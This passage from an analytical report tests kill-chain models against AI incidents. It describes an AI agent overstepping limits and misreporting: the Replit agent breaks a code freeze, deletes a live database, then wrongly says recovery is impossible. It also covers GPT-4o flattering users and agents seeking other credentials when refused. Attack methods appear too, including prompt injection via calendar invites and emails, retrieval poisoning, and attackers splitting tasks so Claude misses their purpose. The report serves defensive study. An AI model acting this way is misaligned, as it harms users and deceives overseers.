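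A staged model without the boundary assumption, such as the one by Nimmo and Hutchins, can still describe a scam, but there may be little evidence about the earlier phases. Allmendinger and colleagues put 3,828 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and for 1,706 of them the records list no organisation that provided or deployed the AI system. An investigator who doesn't know which system the scammer used will struggle to work out how the scammer prepared, or who could have stopped them at that point.

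### Why the counts are not rates

The collections are good evidence that harm occurs both with and without an attacker, and that neither is rare among the reported cases. They are much weaker evidence for the proportions, and they can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular system will be attacked or fail on its own. That would require knowing how many systems were in use and how much work they did.

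*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count mixes three things: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use leads to harm. If accidents double in a year, the reason may just be that people used twice as many agents. The count also misses most attacks that a defence stopped, because few people report them.

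The counts also depend on who reports the incidents. Collections based on news reports favour sudden, dramatic events described in English over slow or widespread harm. Security researchers influence the counts too, since one independent research site is the first source for 75 of the registry's 336 records of generative agents that acted.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* is a 2026 study of a well-known list of security risks. Its corpus is an extreme case. Of the 6,639 labelled incidents, 95% are security problems, because they come from three databases of software vulnerabilities. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI harms and controversies.

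Even collections with similar aims can miss many of each other's incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two collections, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. Either collection alone would have missed at least a third of the 30 distinct incidents.

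The labels are also uncertain. In the registry, a second person checked every record but could see the curator's labels, so the check doesn't show how often two people working separately would have agreed. Language models assigned the labels in the MIT tracker and in the study of 9,001 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their main model with a human coder on 100 incidents and found very high agreement, 0.92 on the scale described above. They also found that two models' labels for the kind of risk agreed closely, but both models were versions of Anthropic's Claude and might make the same mistakes.

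There is less evidence about the tracker's accuracy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its model agrees with the consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the initiative has not completed a systematic validation study. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius, who built the tool, estimates from spot checks that its severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. That figure is for severity, so it can't be used as an error rate for intent.

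An event also usually gets one record, whatever its size. In the registry, a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one lost database. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Some entries described a single person and others described many users. The even split between attacks and accidents in the registry therefore doesn't show how many people each kind harmed.

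Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous, but it is less clear whether that would favour attacks or accidents in the data. They planned a corrections process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data for their analysis.

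The most serious gap for anyone applying a staged model may be the missing information about defences. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not report whether any safeguard held or failed. An analyst can use the registry to find incidents with an attacker, but usually has to look more closely at the individual case to find the phase at which someone could have stopped the attack.

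## Fitting stages to attacks that involve AI

Staged models should fit attacks on AI systems better than they fit other AI incidents, because attacks have an adversary and usually a point of entry. Prompt injection is a good test. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kill chain specifically for prompt injection and compares 36 attacks with its stages.

### Seven stages for prompt injection

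Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" to mean a prompt that works like malware. The initial access stage is the prompt injection, which is complete once the attacker's text is in the material the model reads. Privilege escalation is jailbreaking, or getting the model to do something it would normally refuse. In the reconnaissance stage, the injected text makes the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.

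Persistence keeps the attacker's instructions in place after the first response, for example in a chatbot's long-term memory or in an email that an assistant will read again. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions later. It requires persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, applications or users. In the last stage, actions on objective, the attacker gets what they wanted, such as private data or a payment.

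Several promptware stages take their names from older kill chains, but some come at a different point in the attack. The intruders of 2009 did their reconnaissance before they sent anything. In a promptware attack, the victim's own model does the reconnaissance after the attacker has got in. Attackers who already know the application can skip this stage.

A shorter article, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack on Google Assistant that uses five of the stages. Researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When a user asked the assistant about upcoming meetings, the instructions eventually led it to open Zoom and stream video of the user without their knowledge. The invitation stayed in the calendar, which counts as persistence, and the move from the assistant to Zoom counts as lateral movement. The attack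 involved no reconnaissance and no command and control.

### What the 36 attacks show

The attacks date from February 2023 to January 2026 and include research studies and real incidents. Brodt and colleagues describe them as prominent, so they are not a random sample.

| Stages covered | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
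| 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

By these figures, 22 attacks cover four or more stages. The paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one", a difference too small to matter.

The attacks have come to cover more stages. None of the 2023 attacks covered more than three, whereas seven of the 12 in 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then covered at least four. Persistence appears in none of the 2023 attacks, five or six of the 2024 attacks (the paper gives both numbers) and 12 of the later ones. Lateral movement rose from none in 2023 to three attacks in 2024 and eight since then.

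Most of this growth came between 2023 and 2024, when the average number of stages rose from 2.7 to 3.8. It then rose only to 4.0. The 2023 average is based on just three attacks. Attacks grew longer partly because the targets changed, from chatbots that could do little except answer to assistants that can run code and open other applications. Researchers may also have more reason than criminals to add a stage, because a longer attack makes a more interesting demonstration.

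The paper's list of attacks also shows how often each stage occurs.

| Stage | Attacks that include it (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

Only the first and last stages occur in every attack, and they do so almost by definition, since an attack that never got in or never did anything would not be on the list. So the 2011 claim that an adversary must get through every stage does not hold for prompt injection. A perfect defence against command and control would have affected two of these 36 attacks, and a perfect defence against reconnaissance only one. Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip, combine or merge stages, and they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

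Some stages also serve a different purpose from their 2011 equivalents. Without the 2009 backdoor, the intruders would have stolen nothing. In many newer attacks, the attacker can steal data in the first response, and persistence only lets them steal more later. Blocking persistence is still worthwhile because it limits the damage, but it doesn't prevent the first theft.

The count for command and control probably understates how often attackers gain remote control. In several cases, the attacker used a prompt to make the AI system run ordinary code and then installed conventional malware, which received commands from outside. Brodt and colleagues do not count this as command and control because the commands no longer go through the model. An analyst of such an incident needs two chains, a short one for the prompt and a conventional one for the intrusion that follows.

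Schneier and colleagues recommend that defenders assume initial access will happen and concentrate on the later stages. This makes sense if prompt injection has no complete fix, but it gives up one opportunity to stop the attack. The loss matters more when an attack is short, since defenders still have four opportunities in a five-stage attack but only two in a three-stage attack.

The remaining opportunities are not always independent either. Brodt and colleagues list filters that look for injected instructions among the defences against initial access, and add that the same filters can help against persistence and command and control. A defender should therefore not count one filter as three separate chances to stop an attack.

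### Other ways to divide the same attacks

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides attacks on AI systems differently, into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. Poisoning means placing malicious input where the model will process it, and hijacking begins when the model acts on that input. For agents, the framework adds an optional loop in which the attacker uses one success to poison more data or rewrite the agent's goals.

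In NVIDIA's worked example, an attacker hides instructions in a post on a developer forum, and a company's AI application copies the post into its database. When another user later asks a related question, the application retrieves the post along with internal documents, and the model prepares the documents for the attacker to collect. The attacker never uses the loop and doesn't have to do anything to persist, because the post stays in the database. The company can find and delete the post, but it has no separate act of persisting to detect.

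OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages from its owner's computer. Researchers filed 470 security advisories about it in two and a half months. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) uses six attack stages. Five are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK. The sixth, context manipulation, is new and means changing what the model believes so that it decides to do what the attacker wants.

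Suwansathit and colleagues call context manipulation the defining feature of attacks on agents. But only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the agent's context window, the material the model reads, where most such manipulation takes place. Far more concern conventional software, such as the code that checks who sent a message. The stages were useful for showing how flaws combine. Three flaws of moderate or high severity, spanning the delivery, exploitation, and command and control phases of the original kill chain, together gave an outsider a complete route to running code on the host computer. Someone who assessed each flaw separately could easily have missed this.

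MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the counterpart of ATT&CK. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 15 tactics and 66 techniques the month before. MITRE (2026) has since moved to monthly releases. Attackers' goals seem to change much more slowly than their methods, which is a reason to organise defences around goals or phases. MITRE also records how strong the evidence for each technique is, so users can see which ones researchers have shown to be feasible.

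*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, uses a six-stage lifecycle. It separates insertion, when the attacker plants malicious content, from activation, when the content causes the agent to act. A false entry in an agent's memory may do nothing until a later session, much as the 2009 PDF did nothing until someone opened it. Defenders can use that delay to scan stored material, but only if they know to look, because nothing has gone wrong yet to alert them.

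Truong-Le and colleagues also found 660 cases in which a source had explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack. The safeguard had been directly assessed against that attack in only 278 of them. One could easily use this literature to fill in a table of defences for every stage, but more than half of the pairings would be untested.

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, describes the parts of an attack instead of its stages. Five of the seven parts belong to the injected text: the harmless-looking material that carries it, any disguise, the words that break off the model's previous task, the words that extend what the model will do, and the instruction itself. The other two are how the text gets in and how the results get out. McHugh matches these parts to the promptware stages, but treats the stages as optional and says they need not run in order.

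| Scheme | How it divides an attack | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Brodt and colleagues | Initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, actions on objective | Analysing prompt injections as malware |
| NVIDIA | Recon, poison, hijack, persist, impact, with an optional loop | Deciding where an application needs defences |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation, impact | Sorting flaws in one agent framework |
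| MITRE ATLAS | 16 tactics (November 2025) | Cataloguing techniques |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Insertion, exposure and selection, interpretation and planning, activation and action, persistence and propagation, detection and recovery | Reviewing published attacks and safeguards |
| McHugh | Seven parts, most of them optional | Labelling attacks so that analysts can compare them |

People want stages for different things, which explains many of these differences, though some may arise because stages are a poor fit. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found in *SoK*, a review of prompt injection, that earlier classifications sort attacks by incompatible features, such as the route of delivery, the way the attacker generated the text, or the stage of a kill chain. An application developer has little reason to want the same list as an analyst who compares malicious texts.

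But the schemes also use the same words for different things. Reconnaissance is the attacker's preparation in NVIDIA's chain and something the hijacked model does in the promptware chain. Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, while Suwansathit and colleagues use it to mean gaining the right to run more powerful commands, and put it three places later in the sequence. Someone who reads in an incident report that a defence stopped an attack at privilege escalation needs to know which scheme the writer was using.

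The schemes share a short core: the attacker's input reaches the model, the model acts on it, and harm follows. Which other stages occur depends largely on the application. An attacker can't persist in a chatbot that stores nothing, and has little room for lateral movement from an agent that can't contact other systems. An analyst should start with the core and add only the stages that the application makes possible.

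### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration, showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. It is one of the 36 attacks, and the six checks give mixed results for it.

| Check | EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Yes, though researchers played the part and nobody has documented a real victim. |
| Boundary | Partly. The email came from outside, but anyone may send an email, and Copilot then used access it already had. |
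| Necessity | Probably. Copilot had to retrieve the email, follow it and let data out, and blocking any of these would have stopped this version of the attack. |
| Time | Only at first. The email could wait in the mailbox, but once Copilot used it to answer a question, a person had no real chance to step in. |
| Return | Unknown. A real attacker could try again with different wording. |
| Reconstruction | Yes for the researchers, who designed it. A victim would have to find the email and connect it with the leak. |

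Brodt and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective. That count probably overstates the number of chances to stop the attack. The persistence was the email staying in the mailbox, which every delivered email does unless someone deletes it. McHugh classes the privilege escalation mainly as abuse of access that Copilot already had, and such abuse doesn't require a jailbreak. Defenders had perhaps two good chances, one before Copilot read the email and one before the data left.

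Reuse is a weaker clue here than it was in 2009, because an attacker can rewrite an email with almost no effort, and a filter that looks for the old wording will miss the new version. McHugh suggests that analysts record what the attacker wanted the system to do, rather than the exact words, since many different texts can have the same aim. This may well help them recognise a repeated attack, but the paper does not test this.

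A low success rate per attempt also offers little protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two prompt injection competitions achieved their goal. If an attacker sent 50 different emails, each with an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company's defences may be better or worse than those in the competitions.

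### Two long intrusions

The kill chain fits much better when AI is part of a conventional break-in. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

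Anthropic's account of the campaign has six phases. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, found and tested weaknesses, collected passwords and moved through the systems, and extracted and sorted data. Documentation is listed as the sixth phase but ran throughout the campaign. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Even with so much automation, there was still time between phases. Claude sent several requests a second at its busiest, but the phases took hours. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take.

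The attackers also had to check Claude's results because it sometimes exaggerated them or made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. They were using a 2025 model, and a group with a more reliable one could probably skip some of these checks, so defenders should not rely on them to slow attackers down.

Anthropic could learn more about the attack from the sequence of steps than from any single step. The group had divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Claude could therefore carry out one part of the attack without the context that would show its purpose. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

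The assumption that attackers return with recognisable tools holds less well in this case. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools that many other people use, so finding one on a network would do little to identify the attacker. The way the group connected those tools to Claude may have been more distinctive. But Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, and each victim would have seen mainly its own network.

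The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had an even longer build-up. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the sequence from the exchange's initial report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | A developer on the team that builds Binance's wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the login details. |
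| September | A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code. |
| 20 October | The hackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. |
| 29 October | They began the theft, took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and went on to other currencies. |

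The hackers took US$6.3 billion through unauthorised transfers over nearly four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea disputes this.

The attack clearly passes almost every check. An adversary crossed several boundaries, kept coming back and left enough evidence for Binance to reconstruct the main steps. The exception is necessity. Binance dealt with the June break-in by replacing one computer, which, according to the 2011 account, should have disrupted the chain. But the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team, and three months later they got in through someone else.

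The time between steps also varied widely. Binance had months to respond after the first break-in and nine days after the hackers reached the wallet developers, but only minutes once the money began to move. Its response still froze about US$2.85 billion of assets. But suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and while the theft was under way Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations. A table of defences by phase, with a row for the last phase, might have shown beforehand that these procedures were missing.

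The attack at Binance used AI in only one step, while AI carried out most of the espionage campaign. The kill chain fits both because the attackers had to get through someone else's network, whether a person or an AI carried out the steps. It fits EchoLeak less well because Copilot could already read the data, so the attacker had no network to cross.

### Misuse that breaches nothing

For scams and other misuse that involves no break-in, the ten-phase chain by Nimmo and Hutchins is a better candidate. It addresses SecurityWeek's complaint about kill chains in general that a single chain has to serve many attackers with different approaches.

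The first phase is acquiring assets. Most kill chains start with reconnaissance, but Nimmo and Hutchins point out that people who want to study a target on social media usually need accounts first, and probably an email address or phone number to open them. They count almost anything an operation controls as an asset, including SIM cards, bank accounts and office furniture. Later phases include disguising the assets, engaging with people and keeping the operation going after someone has found it.

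An invented influence campaign illustrates the method. Its operators open accounts through an unusual email provider, give them AI-generated profile pictures and use them to spread links to state media. Investigators who notice this combination of provider and pictures could look for other accounts with it, and perhaps stop them before they post. They could also compare the campaign with other operations. If similar pictures turn up in espionage, harassment and spam, but the email provider doesn't, it makes sense to work on detecting the pictures first.

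In this example, the image generator's output is one of the operation's assets, and investigators can use it as evidence, but the generator has not failed and nobody has attacked it. The chain is less suitable for attacks like EchoLeak, because Nimmo and Hutchins designed it mainly for operations in which people target other people. They say it can also describe attacks by one machine on another.

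A scam with a cloned voice fits a staged model fairly well. The scammer needs a recording of the voice, a phone number, someone to call and a way to receive the money. Each is a possible place to intervene, but different companies control them. The company that makes the voice generator may see the recording, the phone company sees the call, and the bank sees the payment. Any of them might block the scam, but none can easily tell from its own records what the others are seeing. Nimmo and Hutchins wanted a common set of phases partly so that separate teams could share their findings.

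Staged models fit attacks less well as the preparation gets shorter. The students in Almendralejo who made fake nude images of their classmates needed only an app and some ordinary photographs. They presumably already had phones and accounts, and they did not need to search for victims. Before the students used the app, a company could have recognised almost nothing as part of an operation, and the harm began as soon as they shared the first image.

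A company that studies the students' case is more likely to see the same kind of request from people with no connection to Almendralejo, using different photographs, than to see the same students return. It can still learn from the case, but recording the request is more useful than watching for those students.

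## Fitting stages to harm with no attacker

The students in Almendralejo were still adversaries, but in other incidents nobody wanted the harm. An airline's chatbot misinformed a customer, a coding agent deleted a database, and an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, all three were failures without an adversary. They are fairly well documented, so an analyst can try to place them in the seven phases.

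### A wrong answer about a fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow requests made after the trip.

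Moffatt bought a ticket that day for C$794.98 and a return ticket five days later for C$845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline on 11 November, and an employee gave the reduced fare as about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim that fare afterwards. In February 2023 another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

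The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so a language model may have made up the rule, or someone may have typed an outdated policy into a script.

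This is a one-shot harm in the sense that nothing in the conversation had gone wrong before the chatbot's answer. But Air Canada could have found the error earlier by testing the chatbot. It could also have corrected the error during the phone call, or in the five days before Moffatt bought the second ticket.

### A deleted database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he spent more than a week building an app with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

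The agent had permission to change live data, so it didn't have to get past any access control. According to SaaStr, Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and real customers, and Lemkin's team had not realised this.

The agent's instructions were much stricter than its permissions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". But the freeze was only a written instruction, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce it. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a report from The Register held in the AI Incident Database, adds that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin complained about it.

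The accounts disagree about what Lemkin's eleven warnings concerned. SaaStr says he gave them in capital letters about the freeze. The Register places his remark about them next to a different error, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

Lemkin did have a backup. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore it. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that rollback coverage of database changes was already in Replit's documentation, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation.

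The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry, wrongly describes the data loss as permanent.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, had run commands without permission and had destroyed months of work. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, but nobody has confirmed that it panicked. A language model will usually produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and this agent had just been wrong about the backup.

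Masad said Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically. It was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything, according to Fortune (2025). NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, each database now has its own recovery method, and customers on the Core plan can restore production data from any point in the past seven days.

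### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* within days and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. They describe the model's behaviour but do not identify anyone it harmed.

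OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

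Before the launch, OpenAI reviewed the model in several ways:

| Review | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results were generally good, but no test used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. |
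| Safety tests | The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model. |

OpenAI then had to weigh the good results against the testers' doubts, and it launched because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Neither account names the people who made the decision.

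Staff monitored the update for two days after the rollout and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is close to an emergent harm, because the problem seems to have come from combining changes that looked fine separately. It isn't a pure case, because OpenAI's review had an obvious gap.

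### The empty-phase test

An analyst can test the fit by asking, for each phase, whether anyone did what it describes in order to cause the harm. The answer is no for all seven phases in all three incidents. This test is harsh because Hutchins and colleagues defined the phases by what an intruder does. In a more generous test, the analyst ignores the intruder and looks for any event that resembles the phase. The phase is "stretched" if an event fits only under a looser meaning of the term, and "empty" if nothing fits even then.

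Every entry in this table other than "Empty" is a stretch.

| Phase | Air Canada | Replit | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moffatt looked up fares. | The agent queried the database. | OpenAI collected users' ratings. |
| Weaponization | Empty | The agent wrote the commands. | OpenAI combined the changes in one model. |
| Delivery | Moffatt asked an ordinary question. | Lemkin asked for ordinary work on the app. | OpenAI released the update. |
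| Exploitation | The chatbot gave a wrong answer. | The commands ran. | Empty |
| Installation | Empty | Empty | The new model replaced the old one. |
| Command and control | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Actions on objectives | Moffatt paid the full fare. | The records disappeared. | The model flattered users. |

Seven of the 21 entries are empty and the other 14 are stretched. Another analyst could reasonably fill in some of them differently, which is also a sign of a poor fit. For example, the delivery at Air Canada could be Moffatt's question or the chatbot's answer, whereas an analyst would have no such difficulty with the 2009 emails.

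The stretched entries are also of little use to an analyst. If an ordinary question counts as delivery, every conversation with the chatbot starts with a delivery, and the phase no longer separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. In the Air Canada column, the victim carries out both the reconnaissance and the delivery. In the Replit column, one event is entered twice, once as the commands running and once as the records disappearing.

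OpenAI built, tested and released GPT-4o in stages, which makes it look like the best fit for a staged attack model. But OpenAI was the party that needed to prevent the harm, so these were not an attacker's stages.

### Which defences the phases suggest

The forced mapping also affects which defences an analyst would recommend. Hutchins and colleagues' table of defences lists a vigilant user as the way to detect an attack at delivery. In the Air Canada case, this would mean that Moffatt should have followed the link and noticed the contradiction. The airline argued much the same before the tribunal, which found no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A better defence would have been for Air Canada to compare the chatbot's answers with its fare rules before customers relied on them. This comparison has no obvious place in the table because it doesn't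 detect or obstruct an intruder.

The most useful entry for Replit is the "chroot" jail, because separate databases confine an agent in a similar way. But the jail is in the installation row, and that phase is empty for Replit, so an analyst who skipped the empty phases would miss it. The analyst might still think of separate databases when looking at the last row, where the cell for denying the intruder is blank.

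None of the six verbs in the table's column headings covers recovery. But Lemkin recovered the records with a rollback, and OpenAI withdrew its update by restoring the previous model.

The mapping is better at identifying the decision that mattered for GPT-4o. OpenAI could have blocked the delivery by not releasing the update. But an analyst looking for an attack would probably check for tampered training data or false ratings. As far as OpenAI's accounts show, the ratings were genuine, and the problem was how much weight they were given in training. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch.

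### Checks before each action

Someone who favours staged models could drop the seven phases and still make a good case for analysing accidents step by step. Accidents often have precursors. Lemkin had caught the agent making unwanted changes and inventing data before it deleted the database, and OpenAI's testers had sensed something was wrong. An agent also acts one step at a time, so software can check each action before it happens.

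Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a specification for such checks. A system that follows it intercepts every action an agent tries to take through a tool. It can allow the action, block it, modify it, ask a person for approval, or postpone it until more information is available. Some actions are always forbidden, and Errico's examples include dropping a production database. For others, the decision depends on what has happened in the session so far, which the system records as:

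Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Here Cₙ is the record after action n, aₙ is the action and oₙ is its output. The last term, δₙ, stands for signals the system derives, such as how sensitive the data is and how far the action has moved from the user's request. The record matters because two actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. An agent may have permission to read customer data and to email business partners, but an email to a partner just after it reads that data could be a leak.

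Errico applies the same check to intent drift, in which an agent's own reasoning gradually moves its actions away from the user's request, "without adversarial manipulation". Suppose a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client's account and searches the client's emails. One email mentions a competitor's prices, so the agent searches for data on the competitor, and eventually opens confidential strategy documents. Every step has a plausible reason, and nobody has planted instructions.

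Errico describes four stages of an attack: injection, hijacking, execution and impact. A check comes between hijacking and execution. Drift involves no injection, but a harmful action still has to pass the same check.

This argument is strong in the Replit case, where a rule against deleting production data would probably have saved Lemkin's records whatever the agent's reason for the command. But Errico's sample rule matches the words "DROP DATABASE", and an agent can delete the same records with other commands. Replit also kept test data and live data together, so a rule broad enough to protect the live records would also have blocked routine deletions of test data. A check that took the session into account could have detected that a deletion contradicted the freeze.

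It is less clear that a measure of drift would have helped. Errico proposes comparing numerical representations of each action and the original request, and intervening when the difference passes a threshold the operator sets. That suits a gradual drift like the one before the client meeting, but a single destructive command might come before the measure had risen far. AARM is also a specification, not a finished product, so its thresholds still need testing on real agents.

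The checks apply to actions taken through tools, so they would not have corrected Air Canada's chatbot or made GPT-4o less flattering. OpenAI did check the GPT-4o update before launching it, and the update passed. A check can stop harm regardless of its cause, but only if it tests for that kind of harm.

### Two kinds of sequence

Errico's argument shows that following events in order can be useful. Every incident has a sequence of events, whether or not anyone intended the outcome. A staged attack model describes only a sequence of steps that an adversary must complete to reach a goal.

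Attacks and accidents differ most when a defender blocks a step. An intruder who can't use one route will look for another, which is why defenders want several layers. If Air Canada corrects its chatbot, nobody is looking for another way to mislead its customers, so a single good fix can do more against an accident than against an adversary.

Agents complicate this because they may work around obstacles while trying to finish an ordinary task. Errico describes an agent that is refused permission and searches for other credentials instead of reporting the problem. The agent has no harmful goal, but blocking one route may not be enough to contain it. An analyst should therefore ask whether the system can search for alternatives, even when the answer to the adversary check is no.

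Precursors can also be weaker evidence when there is no attacker. A malicious email is evidence of an attack even if nobody opens it, but an empty query result is usually harmless. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 empty results led to a deletion, an alarm for every empty result would be false 999 times out of 1,000. Unauthorised changes during a freeze are a much better warning because they should never happen.

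Multiplying probabilities still works for an accident, but the probabilities describe ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot answers 2% of fare questions wrongly and half of the customers who get a wrong answer act on it. Out of 5,000 people who ask, about 50, or 1%, will be harmed. The total depends on how many people use the chatbot, not on how many times an attacker tries. Accidents are worth studying because the same fault can affect every later user until someone fixes it, just as failed attacks were worth studying in 2011 because the intruders might reuse their tools.

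### What a record of causes would ask for

If the phases don't fit, an investigator needs another way to decide what to record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, organise the record around three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and the code that connects the model to users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to the particular use, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind, so an investigator can record that the Replit agent ignored an instruction without accepting that it panicked.

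This record can include an attacker, since a prompt injection counts as a contextual factor, but no category requires one. The framework is meant for agents, though much of it also applies to chatbots.

| | Air Canada | Replit | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Unknown | The platform could not enforce a freeze. | The new mix of reward signals favoured agreeable answers. |
| Contextual factors | Possibly outdated or conflicting information about fares | The agent had access to live data but not to the internal documentation. | Users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse. |
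| Cognitive errors | The chatbot misstated the refund rule. | The agent acted against the freeze and was wrong about the rollback. | The model put users' approval ahead of honest answers. |
| Evidence still needed | The chatbot's design, instructions and source of information | The full log of commands and results, and the state of the database before and after | The records of each training change and the full test results |

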